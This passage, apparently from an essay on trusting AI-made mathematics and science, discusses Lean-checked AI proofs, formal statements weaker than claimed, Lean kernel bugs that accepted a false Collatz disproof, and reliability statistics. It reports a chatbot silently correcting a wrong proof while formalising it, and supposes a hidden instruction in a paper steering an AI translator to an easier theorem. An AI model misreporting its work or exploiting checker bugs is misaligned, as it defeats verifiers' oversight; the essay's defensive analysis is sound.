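Kontorovich himself raises the obvious objection to the second argument, that more than one paper in 100 in the existing literature probably contains an error. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, collects some evidence for this. The mathematician Melvyn Nathanson wrote that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed, and one study found that published mathematics is not notably freer of error than other fields and that corrections are rare. Yet mathematicians build on these papers every day, so a non-zero error rate does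 not make a body of mathematics unusable. If a theorem depends on 20 earlier papers, each with a 1 per cent chance of a serious error, the chance that all 20 are sound is only about 82 per cent. Mathematicians accept such risks because they expect most errors to be fixable and because the most important papers get the most readers.

Kontorovich answers that readers know how to judge human papers by clues such as how the author handles awkward cases or whether a technique is being used in the normal way. A hundred papers a day from one source would all look alike, so these clues would not separate the good ones from the bad. I find this the best part of the argument. His imaginary system would produce 36,500 papers a year, far more than the usual readers could cover, and 365 of them would be flawed. But this is a reason not to believe the papers unread. A mathematician who needs only one of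 them can check that one, and can look through the others for ideas.

A rough test came in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. Kevin Buzzard reports in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that three papers, all without Lean code, have since been retracted over a sign error. That is under 1 per cent of the papers without Lean code, close to the rate Kontorovich imagined, but it counts only the errors people found in about a month.

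### Seventeen million lines

Until recently, formal proofs were too laborious for most research. The project Hales led to formalise his proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 person-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had formalised a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had written with Claude. The hypothesis is a statement about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, and neither he nor anyone else had read it. In the note, Fukui recounts, Alpöge said that he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument.

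The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four tests that Buzzard had published the week before: the formal statement must be the right one, the code must compile, it must prove that statement rather than a similar one, and the proof must be valid. Dozens of people compiled the code. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged each check as it finished. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, the results depended only on the three standard axioms, and nanoda, a checker written independently of Lean's kernel, accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

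The proof is one of the clearest successes for the verification-based view, because the people who certified it did not need to understand it or judge how often Claude is right.

The same check can find errors in proofs written by people. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a 60-page paper claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. A reviewer did not look for a mistake but thought, given the long history of failed attempts, that there was very probably one, and suggested formalising the argument in Lean. Fukui spent months doing so with AI agents. The last step could not be completed until Fukui wrote down, as a separate assumption, something the manuscript had skipped. The manuscript had treated a formula that is not a perfect square as if its values could never be squares. That inference fails for t² + 1, which is not the square of any polynomial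 but equals 1, a square, at t = 0.

### When the formal statement says something else

Buzzard gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's last theorem. The statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. This mistake is harmless because nobody could prove the statement and someone would wonder why, but a mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous.

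According to Fukui, Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early formal version of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean depended on a value nobody had deliberately chosen. The hypothesis concerns a function that has no value at the point s = 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so it assigns one. If that value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Two other mathematicians showed that it is about −0.98, and the current version excludes s = 1. All this happened years before Alpöge's proof, when nobody had a stake in the answer.

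One paper in OpenAI's release claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, without any restrictions. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive but narrower result. Buzzard counts about 38 such mismatches among the 290 theorems that came with code. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw a Lean file beside the paper could easily have assumed it did.

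Mickus and Petkevičius found the same problem when they audited ten linked projects on faster ways to multiply whole numbers. Five were marked "Proved", but only three of these prove the full claim. The other two prove it only for particular constants.

A user who relies on an AI system to compare the statements must again ask how reliable an opaque system is. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9 per cent of the results that Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted as formalised were weakened versions. GPT-6 Sol accepted none wrongly but recognised only 52.4 per cent of the genuine formalisations.

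People also find it hard to check definitions when they are long. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is decent evidence, since a random mistake in the definitions would more likely have made the theorem false, but it is much weaker than checking them.

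A formal proof can pass even when the written proof it is based on is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. When asked to put the proof into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have concluded that the written proof was correct.

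Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. At one point OpenAI's paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so the Lean theorem is weaker. They argue that the computer has established the final theorem but people still need to check the steps in the paper, although they do not say that the paper is wrong. This matters most to mathematicians who want to reuse one of those steps elsewhere.

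### What the experts added to the Yang–Mills proof

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and physicists have used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. Five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, agreed to examine the proof before it went public.

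The computer had already confirmed that the formal proof was valid. According to Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". A formal theorem can establish only that an object with certain listed properties exists. If the list is too short, some other theory may have all of them. The committee found that the theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that its object was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, a problem that proof-checking software does not check for.

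So the first version of the claim had a valid proof but still fell short. OpenAI had chosen the statement itself, whereas other people had fixed the statement of the Riemann hypothesis years in advance. Fukui thinks a statement deserves more scrutiny when whoever proves it also chose it, and this case is good evidence for that.

Critics wanted to see the material at once, but the committee kept it private while it worked. On 25 November it released everything it still held, marked as unassessed. It maintained that a short delay is useful but accepted that the wider physics community should set the policy. A pragmatist might side with the critics because more people can find more faults, but releasing the weak theorem without explanation would also have spread a false impression faster.

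### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture states that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly apply one rule: if the number is even, you halve it, and if it is odd, you triple it and add one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with the help of AI. It had no gaps marked "sorry", and Lean's kernel accepted it, but it was invalid. The kernel had a bug that let it accept proofs it should have rejected. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of "False", a statement that is false by definition, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the official note on the repaired version released that day, confirms that the bug could have made the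 kernel accept any theorem. De Moura later published a postmortem, and skybrian posted long excerpts from it on the discussion site Tildes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The logic was sound, but the program that was supposed to carry it out had a fault. This is reassuring about the axioms, but it is little help to people who had relied on the program.

An independent checker should have caught the false proof, and the current version of nanoda did not have the kernel's bug. But a version only a week older accepted the file because of a different bug, which somebody had reported and the developers had just fixed. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its programmers had copied that part of the kernel's design.

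The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes another fault, which Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol and the developers fixed six days before the Collatz bug. In September, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) listed three more that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models, and nanoda too had accepted the false proof from one of them. All three required a deliberately built file, so they cast little doubt on the theorems people had already proved in the normal way.

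These bugs raise a problem for the idea that the source of an output doesn't matter once the output has been checked. An ordinary author is very unlikely to stumble on one, but a source that is looking for one may well find it. The better AI systems get at finding faults in software, the better the checker has to be. Checking a multiplication, by contrast, gives a dishonest source almost nothing to attack. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

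Breitner's own response was a checker called con-leche. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that Claude wrote it under Breitner's close supervision, along with a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent, provided set theory is. Lean's official kernel checks that proof, which is a little circular, and a fault in the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program could still make it accept a false proof. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into a second programming language, so a false proof would now have to get past both versions and the older checkers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed them all.

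Lean's developers fixed the Collatz bug within three days of the false disproof, whereas OPERA's physicists needed months to find a loose cable. It helped a great deal that everyone knew the conclusion was suspicious and could run the file themselves. The developers also used the failure to improve the method, as the pragmatist recommends.

### Where no such check exists

Most requests to AI systems come with no formal statement to check the output against. A doctor can check any sentence in a summary of a patient's history against the record, but to find out whether the summary omits something important, she has to read the whole record, which is the work the summary was meant to save her. If she asks the system whether the patient should have an operation, even a second doctor with unlimited time may reasonably disagree with the answer.

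Time is the problem in other cases. A self-driving car may have a fraction of a second in which to brake. Engineers can add a monitor, a simple program that takes over when the car gets too close to something. A car moving at speed v that can slow down at a rate d needs a distance of

v²/(2d)

to stop, so at 20 metres per second, braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres. Engineers can prove that a monitor with this rule, plus an allowance for its own delay, will brake in time. But the proof assumes that the monitor knows where the obstacle is. If a neural network supplies that information and has failed to notice a pedestrian, the monitor will follow its rule perfectly and the car will hit her.

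Why not prove that the network itself is right? A very small one shows the difficulty. Suppose it takes a number x between 0 and 2, computes

h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1),

and returns y = 2h₁ − h₂. We want to prove that y never exceeds 3.5. The quick method puts limits on each part. Since h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ is at least 0, y is at most 4. This is true but does not prove what we wanted, because it ignores the fact that h₂ is 1 when h₁ is 2. The exact method splits the problem according to whether each unit is switched on. For x up to 1, y = 2x, which is at most 2. Above that, y = x + 1, which is at most 3. So the claim is true. But each extra unit can double the number of cases, and 300 units can give up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

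Clever methods avoid checking most of these cases. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of networks of that size, which belonged to an experimental system for preventing aircraft collisions. One property was that if another aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for one of its possible instructions stays below a fixed limit. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, which suggests that no method will be fast for every network. Later programs can handle much larger networks, but they usually prove only local properties, for example that no tiny change to one photograph will alter its label, which may still be wrong. A proof about all photographs would need a formula for "contains a pedestrian", and nobody has one.

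### Is a correct proof enough?

The philosopher James Weatherall and the mathematician Jesse Wolfson object to the view even for mathematical proofs. They argue that a proof's epistemic value does not come from its formal correctness, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for that value.

People learned a great deal from the calculus that Berkeley criticised, and Wiles's flawed 1993 proof contained most of the ideas that later worked. Conversely, on the day the proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed every test, hardly anyone could have said why the hypothesis is true.

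In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher, says he believes results that have passed Lean's checks but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He says he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. By that standard, most of us do not know that Fermat's last theorem is true. The standard seems right for a mathematician who wants to understand the subject, but much too strict for an engineer or cryptographer who only needs a theorem to be true. For them, Lean's check is a better reason than most people have for most of what they rely on.

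Mathematicians are still working on the proof now that it has been checked. Fukui reports that within five days of Alpöge's release, someone had produced a version about 150 times shorter, and three mathematicians had proposed a joint project to write one that people can read. A readable proof may also help people judge how far to rely on a result, since it took people who understood Yang–Mills theory to notice that a valid theorem did not yet establish enough about it.

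## The view that past success is not enough

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without asking how often Claude had been right before. Some philosophers think that no record of past success, however good, could have been enough. One of their arguments concerns what a system learns from its examples, and another concerns who can take responsibility for its results.

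### Plus and quus

Tanswell and Berg start from a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein's later work and published in 1982. Kripke defined an operation called quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

In one thought experiment, a woman who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the same answers as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so she should have said 5. Her earlier sums don't show which she meant, because plus and quus give the same answers to all of them. She might say that she learned a general method: count out two heaps, push them together and count the result. But the sceptic can raise the same doubt about "count", which may have meant something different for heaps of 57 or more.

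Kripke was asking what makes it true that she meant addition. Tanswell and Berg ask how anyone could know which pattern a language model's outputs will follow next. They assume that the model isn't following a rule at all. A random number generator might happen to print 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, which fits the rule "add 2 each time", but the next number could be anything. Even a perfectly regular formula can do this:

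2n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5)(n − 6)(n − 7).

For n from 1 to 7, the long product is zero, so the formula gives those seven numbers. At n = 8, it gives 16 + 5,040c, which can be any number, depending on c.

Similarly, a model that has learned from finitely many examples may have picked up a pattern that matches addition only up to some enormous total, however many of its sums people have checked. Whether the pattern departs from addition could also depend on the setting. In one of Tanswell and Berg's examples, a model treats 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it gives 5. So checking that the model has used every symbol correctly before isn't enough. The same worry applies to its definitions and rules of inference.

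Ordinary software can behave a little like quus. Tanswell and Berg report that Google's calculator gave 0 for 999,999,999,999,999 minus 999,999,999,999,998 because of how it handled very large numbers. Engineers know why such arithmetic fails and roughly where, but nobody can look up where a language model's version of addition stops matching ours.

This is close to Hume's problem of induction, which applies to all reasoning from past cases to new ones. Tanswell and Berg want a narrower argument, so they add evidence that language models in particular do fail in this way. Early models could reliably prove that √2 is irrational but often failed with √3 or √23. They could also explain how to invert a 3 × 3 matrix but made numerous mistakes when inverting one, whereas a student who explained the method that well would usually be able to use it.

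### What a perfect record would be worth

Tanswell and Berg compare a hypothetical future model that passes every test of its mathematics to the Miller–Rabin primality test. Mathematicians do not accept Miller–Rabin as proof that a number is prime, however many trials the number passes.

To test an odd number n, we write n − 1 as 2ˢd, where d is odd. We choose a random whole number a smaller than n and find the remainder when n divides aᵈ. We then square that remainder up to s − 1 times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. If neither happens, n is certainly not prime.

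For example, if n = 221 = 13 × 17, then n − 1 = 220 = 2² × 55, so there are two remainders to check. With a = 137 they are 188 and 205, which proves that 221 is not prime. But with a = 174 they are 47 and 220, so 221 passes. At most a quarter of the possible values of a give this false result, so a non-prime number has at most a (1/4)ᵏ chance of passing k independent trials.

Tanswell and Berg think that no degree of reliability, not even a perfect record, gives us a mathematical justification for a model's theorem. We could be "almost completely certain" that the theorem is true, but they think our reason would still be of the same kind as the reason a passed primality test gives us to believe that a number is prime.

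The comparison favors the model in one respect, because the bound of one quarter is a theorem that covers every non-prime number, and the person running the test controls the random choices. Nobody has a theorem like that about a language model. Repeated runs of a model also aren't independent. If it has learned a deviant concept of a continuous function, every run may go wrong in the same place, just as all of OPERA's neutrinos appeared to arrive early.

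In another respect the comparison is unfair, because a model can write out a proof. Tanswell and Berg accept that an expert may be able to read such a proof step by step, and that its origin then does not matter. Their comparison therefore applies only to proofs that nobody has checked, and they need a separate argument to show that checking does not easily solve the problem.

### Watching for rare mistakes

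The writer Cory Doctorow describes a person who works with a machine's help as a centaur, with a human head and a horse's strength. One example is a chess grandmaster who trains with a computer but plays her own games. In a reverse centaur, the machine does the main work while a person watches for mistakes, as when a driver supervises a car's autopilot. Tanswell and Berg think a mathematician who checks AI proofs is also part of a reverse centaur.

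People are bad at staying alert for something that rarely happens. Mathematicians also rely on habits they developed by reading one another's work. Some studies suggest that they check the main idea and ask whether the author has used suitable tools, although eye-tracking studies suggest that they read line by line. Either way, they expect the author to write in good faith and to get the routine parts right. A model could make a mistake in a routine sentence where no competent mathematician would go wrong, and its writing is fluent enough to hide it.

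Tanswell and Berg add that checking will become harder as models improve, because readers will meet fewer errors. They may be right, but the proofs that readers accept could still become more reliable. Suppose a model makes a serious error in one proof in 10 and readers miss 20 per cent of these errors. Readers then accept two flawed proofs in every 100 they check. If the model improves to one error in 1,000 proofs, and readers get bored and miss 80 per cent, they accept fewer than one flawed proof in 1,000. But all of that improvement comes from the model, because the readers have become worse at catching errors. Readers who believe its proofs would be relying mainly on its record, which is what Tanswell and Berg object to.

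They go too far in calling the hope of properly checking a proof of any complexity "largely a mirage". MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026) describes how an internal OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, related to a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946. Prominent mathematicians verified the argument and published a companion paper. One of them said he would have recommended it if a person had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*. But this was a famous problem, and an ordinary result will not attract such readers.

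AI systems can also help watch for errors. On the day of the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. A reader who is told which line supposedly fails can check it herself without trusting the AI that flagged it. But if an AI reviewer finds no errors, she needs to know how often it misses them.

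### Translating a proof for Lean

Tedium doesn't make a proof assistant less reliable, so an obvious suggestion is to have an AI system translate an ordinary written proof into Lean and have its kernel check the result. Tanswell and Berg reply that the translator is itself a language model and may use deviant concepts.

If Lean rejects the result, the translation may be at fault, since it can go wrong in many ways. They think an acceptance is better evidence, because a mistake is unlikely to turn an invalid proof into a valid one, but nobody knows how unlikely. The model might add an assumption, argue in a circle or prove something trivial. An author who wanted a prize could hide an instruction in the paper telling the translator to formalise an easier theorem. To rule out these problems, somebody would have to read the formal proof, and would again be watching for rare mistakes.

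Some of these fears have come true. The chatbot silently corrected a wrong factorisation before Lean accepted it, which is roughly what Tanswell and Berg describe. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed that even the kernel can fail, which they did not expect. But rejections have been more useful than they expected. After repeated attempts to formalise one step of the magic-square paper failed, Fukui found a real error in that step.

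Their argument is about using Lean to certify a written proof, which nobody needed to do for the Riemann hypothesis. Other people had already put the formal statement into Mathlib, and the Lean code was itself the proof. If Claude had a deviant concept of addition, the steps that depended on it would have failed in Lean's kernel. Talia Ringer, whom Tanswell and Berg quote, likewise says that a language model's unreliability does not matter when it writes formal proofs of theorems that people have already stated.

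Tanswell and Berg could answer that nobody has mathematical justification for the Riemann hypothesis yet, because nobody has followed the argument. Tymoczko raised the same objection about the Four Colour Theorem, and it would be just as strong if the model's concepts were exactly ours.

### People learn from examples too

A child also learns addition from finitely many sums, and her past answers fit quus as well as a model's do. So why should we trust a mathematician more than a model with the same record?

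Tanswell and Berg answer that people have similar biology and culture. They add that, in long experience, people rarely extend a concept in different ways and can easily resolve the difference when they do. In their view, mathematical knowledge depends on this widespread agreement. They compare a language model to an alien intelligence because it does not share our background and we already know that it responds in strange ways.

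Human agreement is a little less secure than this suggests. In 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a theorem that any convergent sum of infinitely many continuous functions is also continuous. Niels Henrik Abel pointed out in 1826 that some sums seemed to be exceptions. Mathematicians resolved the problem only after about another twenty years, by separating two kinds of convergence that Cauchy's wording had not clearly distinguished.

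Models may also be less alien than Tanswell and Berg think. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024), in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, also start from Wittgenstein's view that a rule does not determine how people will use it. They describe people as "inherently misaligned" and think that shared training and life in social groups lead people to use rules in similar ways. They ask how developers could use similar methods on machines. Developers already train language models on a huge amount of human mathematics and correct many of their answers. The models have therefore had some of the training that keeps mathematicians in agreement, though they lack the shared bodies and childhoods.

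Much of Tanswell and Berg's case for treating models differently from humans is that models are known to be unpredictable, though they say that nothing in their argument requires models to stay unreliable. Their claim holds for the quus puzzle, which applies to any record, however reliable. But the puzzle applies to every human record too, so they need another reason to treat models differently. Most of their examples of unpredictability involve GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they note that newer models were already doing much better when the paper went to press at the end of 2025.

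A year later, AI systems had proved the Riemann hypothesis and the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, and had disproved Erdős's conjecture. A system whose concepts shifted at random could hardly have done this. The papers that OpenAI released without Lean code are better evidence of this than the formal proofs, because the Lean kernel rejects failed attempts and the public sees only the proofs that passed. The few known retractions among those papers were over a wrong sign, the kind of mistake human mathematicians make.

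The claim that models are erratic is therefore much weaker than it was, at least in mathematics. The appeal to a shared background still has some force. If a colleague moves into a field where nobody has checked her work, our similarity to her gives us reason to expect her to use its concepts as we would. With a model, we have its record and whatever researchers can learn about its workings, which may be weaker evidence about unfamiliar cases. But this is an ordinary gap in the evidence that more varied tests would narrow, unlike the challenge from Kripke's sceptic, which no amount of testing could answer.

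### Who can answer for the result?

*We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) implies that relying on a model in science would be a problem even if everyone agreed that it had learned the right concepts, because nobody can take proper responsibility for its results.

Koskinen begins with how scientists depend on one another. In a large team, a biologist may use a statistician's analysis that she could not repeat or even follow. John Hardwig argued in the 1980s that such work is possible only because scientists trust their colleagues. The biologist trusts the statistician not to invent data or cut corners, and if he does, he has betrayed her. She has grounds for this trust, because scientists train one another, review one another's papers and keep records that others can check. Koskinen calls this account the necessary trust view and finds it convincing.

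Traditional instruments fit the account easily. When we cross a bridge, we trust the engineers who designed it, and a biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can trust the people who do. Koskinen argues that deep learning leaves scientists with no one to trust in this way, because the developers can't follow all the relevant steps either. The developers therefore can't take full, informed responsibility for the outputs, and scientists who rely on such a system do so blindly.

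Koskinen argues that the responsible person has to understand the steps partly because research involves choices about values. Suppose a laboratory examines tissue slides to find out whether a chemical causes tumours, and some slides are borderline. Counting them as tumours makes the laboratory more likely to condemn a harmless chemical, while counting them as healthy makes it more likely to miss a dangerous one. A pathologist can explain how she handled these slides, and her colleagues can object. If a neural network sorts the slides, its treatment of the borderline ones results from its training, and perhaps nobody chose it.

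Koskinen considers whether a scientist and her AI system could count as a single agent, with the scientist answering for both. The philosopher Andy Clark has argued that a tool can become part of a person's mind, and that we shouldn't expect her to monitor it when she does not monitor her own memory. Koskinen replies that science is stricter than everyday life about memory too, since historians do not accept a recollection as evidence without question. A scientist may not understand her own private thoughts, but she has to give a public justification that others can examine without knowing what went on in her head. When her claim rests on a network's output, she may have no such justification to give. Koskinen does not object to a network that only suggests a hypothesis for scientists to test by other means.

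### Developers, testers and institutions

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen's standard for taking responsibility is too demanding. People can take responsibility for a system if they design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable, even if they do not understand every step. Parents are responsible for the damage their three-year-old does, although nobody fully understands the child's brain. Scientists do not fully understand their own minds either, so by Koskinen's standard they could not take responsibility even for their own work. Peters also worries that companies could use Koskinen's view to excuse themselves by saying that their systems are too opaque for anyone to be responsible.

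The example of the child is weak. His parents may have to pay for a window he breaks, but that gives nobody a reason to believe what he says. Koskinen made a similar distinction in her 2024 reply. She said that developers can be morally and sometimes legally responsible for a tool without being able to take "informed epistemic responsibility" for its results.

The comparison with scientists' own minds is harder to answer. Koskinen replies that scientists can publish everything their colleagues need to evaluate a conclusion. Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty*, doubts that this separates scientists from AI systems. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan can point to plaques in a particular region and cite her training and past accuracy. Peters thinks that software for explaining AI outputs can offer much the same. It can highlight the part of the scan that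 affected the result, and developers can test the explanation by masking that part to see whether the system does worse. Some uncertainty will remain, so Peters suggests treating trust as a matter of degree.

This works best when the software highlights something doctors already associate with the disease. A second doctor can look at the plaques and judge for herself whether they support the diagnosis. If the software highlights a region nobody associates with Alzheimer's, she learns which region the network relied on but not why she should accept its answer.

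A different reply puts the responsibility on the people who test a system. *Of opaque oracles* discusses AlphaFold2, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. The paper argues that scientists need good empirical evidence that the system is reliable for their purpose, and trustworthy researchers who tested it properly, but do not need to trust that anyone understands it. In 2020, for example, the organisers of a competition gave AlphaFold2 the sequences of proteins whose structures were not yet public. They could explain how they had chosen the proteins and measured the errors, and they would have been to blame if they had leaked the answers.

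This seems the best reply to Koskinen, because it makes people responsible for something they do understand. The mathematicians who certified the Riemann proof were in this position. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their statement of "full confidence" in the proof, which they could defend by describing their checks. Testers could also deal with part of the problem about values by showing the network many borderline slides, counting how often it classified them as tumours and publishing the result. Other scientists could then object if they thought the rate was too high or too low. The testers still couldn't explain why the network classified a particular slide as it did, or answer for kinds of slide they had never tested.

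Institutions can take responsibility as well. Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven (2025), in *Foundation models for research*, would reserve the word "trust" for people and organisations and say that we "rely" on models, so that it stays clear who is responsible. At the National Hurricane Center, for example, forecasters decide how much weight to give the DeepMind model, and they issue the official forecast in the Center's name. If the predicted track is badly wrong, the public can demand an explanation from them.

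*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) makes a bigger change to the usual picture of scientific knowledge. The paper argues that we cannot accept all three of the following claims:

- AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
- Predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless someone could derive them from established scientific principles.
- Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque.

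It keeps the first two and rejects the third, using Alexander Bird's view that science as a whole can know something no individual scientist knows. A defender of necessary trust could accept this and still want to know whom to ask when a prediction fails.

### No justification, or the wrong kind?

Tanswell and Berg make two conflicting claims about past success. When they discuss automatic formalisation, they write that past success "is no indicator" that a model will go on translating proofs correctly. Elsewhere they allow that a good record could make us almost completely certain of a result. If past success were no evidence at all, we would have no more reason to trust a model with its next sum if it had done a billion correctly than if it had got them all wrong. The comparison with Miller–Rabin would also fail, because people who use that test have an excellent reason to believe that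 their number is prime.

Their arguments support a weaker claim, that a record of success gives a mathematician the wrong kind of justification, because she wants the steps of the proof to convince her. Tanswell and Berg say in a footnote that a more reliable model might still provide non-mathematical evidence that a theorem is true.

Koskinen's claim is also about the kind of justification. She accepts that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists establish that opaque systems are reliable, but she objects that reliability does not give scientists anyone to trust. Duede assumes that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning and says that the grounds for doing so are of a new kind.

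Whether the wrong kind of justification is good enough depends on what a person needs it for. A hurricane forecaster doesn't need a mathematical proof, since nobody could prove where a storm will come ashore. She can defend her forecast by explaining how she tested the model and why she followed it. The model may have learned something like quus, but this matters to her only if it makes the next forecast less likely to be right. To judge that, she has to know how much evidence its two good seasons provide about the next forecast.

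## How much a record of successful use shows

Suppose the DeepMind model has covered 30 storms without a disastrous forecast. The chance of a disastrous forecast for the next storm could still be as high as about 10 per cent, according to a simple statistical rule for records with no failures.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a system fails in a single use. If the uses are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The borderline value satisfies

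(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 uses without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below three in 1,000. After a million such uses, the limit falls to three in a million.

Whether a failure rate is low enough depends on how much harm each failure does and how often the system is used. If a wrong output does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the system has to be right more than 99 per cent of the time to do more good than harm, and about 300 uses without a failure would support that. But if people send a chatbot 100 million requests a day, a failure rate of three in a million still allows 300 failures a day.

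A forecaster who only wants to know which of two models to follow needs less evidence. If the models were equally good, the chance of the DeepMind model beating its rival in at least 24 of 30 storms would be below one in a thousand. So 30 storms can show that one model is better than another while leaving open whether it will fail badly in one storm out of ten.

### Even odds

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program that has never failed is likely to keep going. Suppose it fails at some constant but unknown rate λ per hour, so that its chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt), and suppose it has already run for t₀ hours without failing. To represent an observer who knows nothing else about the program, they in effect treat every value of λ as equally plausible before the test. The clean run makes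 high rates less plausible, in proportion to e^(−λt₀). Averaging over all the rates with these weights gives

chance of t more hours without failure = t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 91 per cent chance of running another 100 hours without one, a 50 per cent chance of running another 1,000, and a 10 per cent chance of running another 9,000.

Few users are so ignorant, and the full version of the formula takes into account what they already believe. But when the goal is very high reliability, the conclusion depends almost entirely on that prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini describe someone who wants even odds of a million hours without a failure but can test for only 1,000. That person has to more or less believe in those odds before the test, which adds very little. Littlewood and Strigini accept such a belief only if it has a scientific basis. An engineer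 may have one for a bridge of a familiar design, but it is harder to see where anyone would get one for a new neural network.

### Failures too rare to test for

For some aircraft equipment, regulators require fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure. By the rule of three, a test would have to run for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure to establish this rate.

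Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, that the obvious ways around this fail too. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. When engineers tested a command and control system this way, Littlewood and Strigini report, the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. This happened because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that rarely cause failures stay hidden. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

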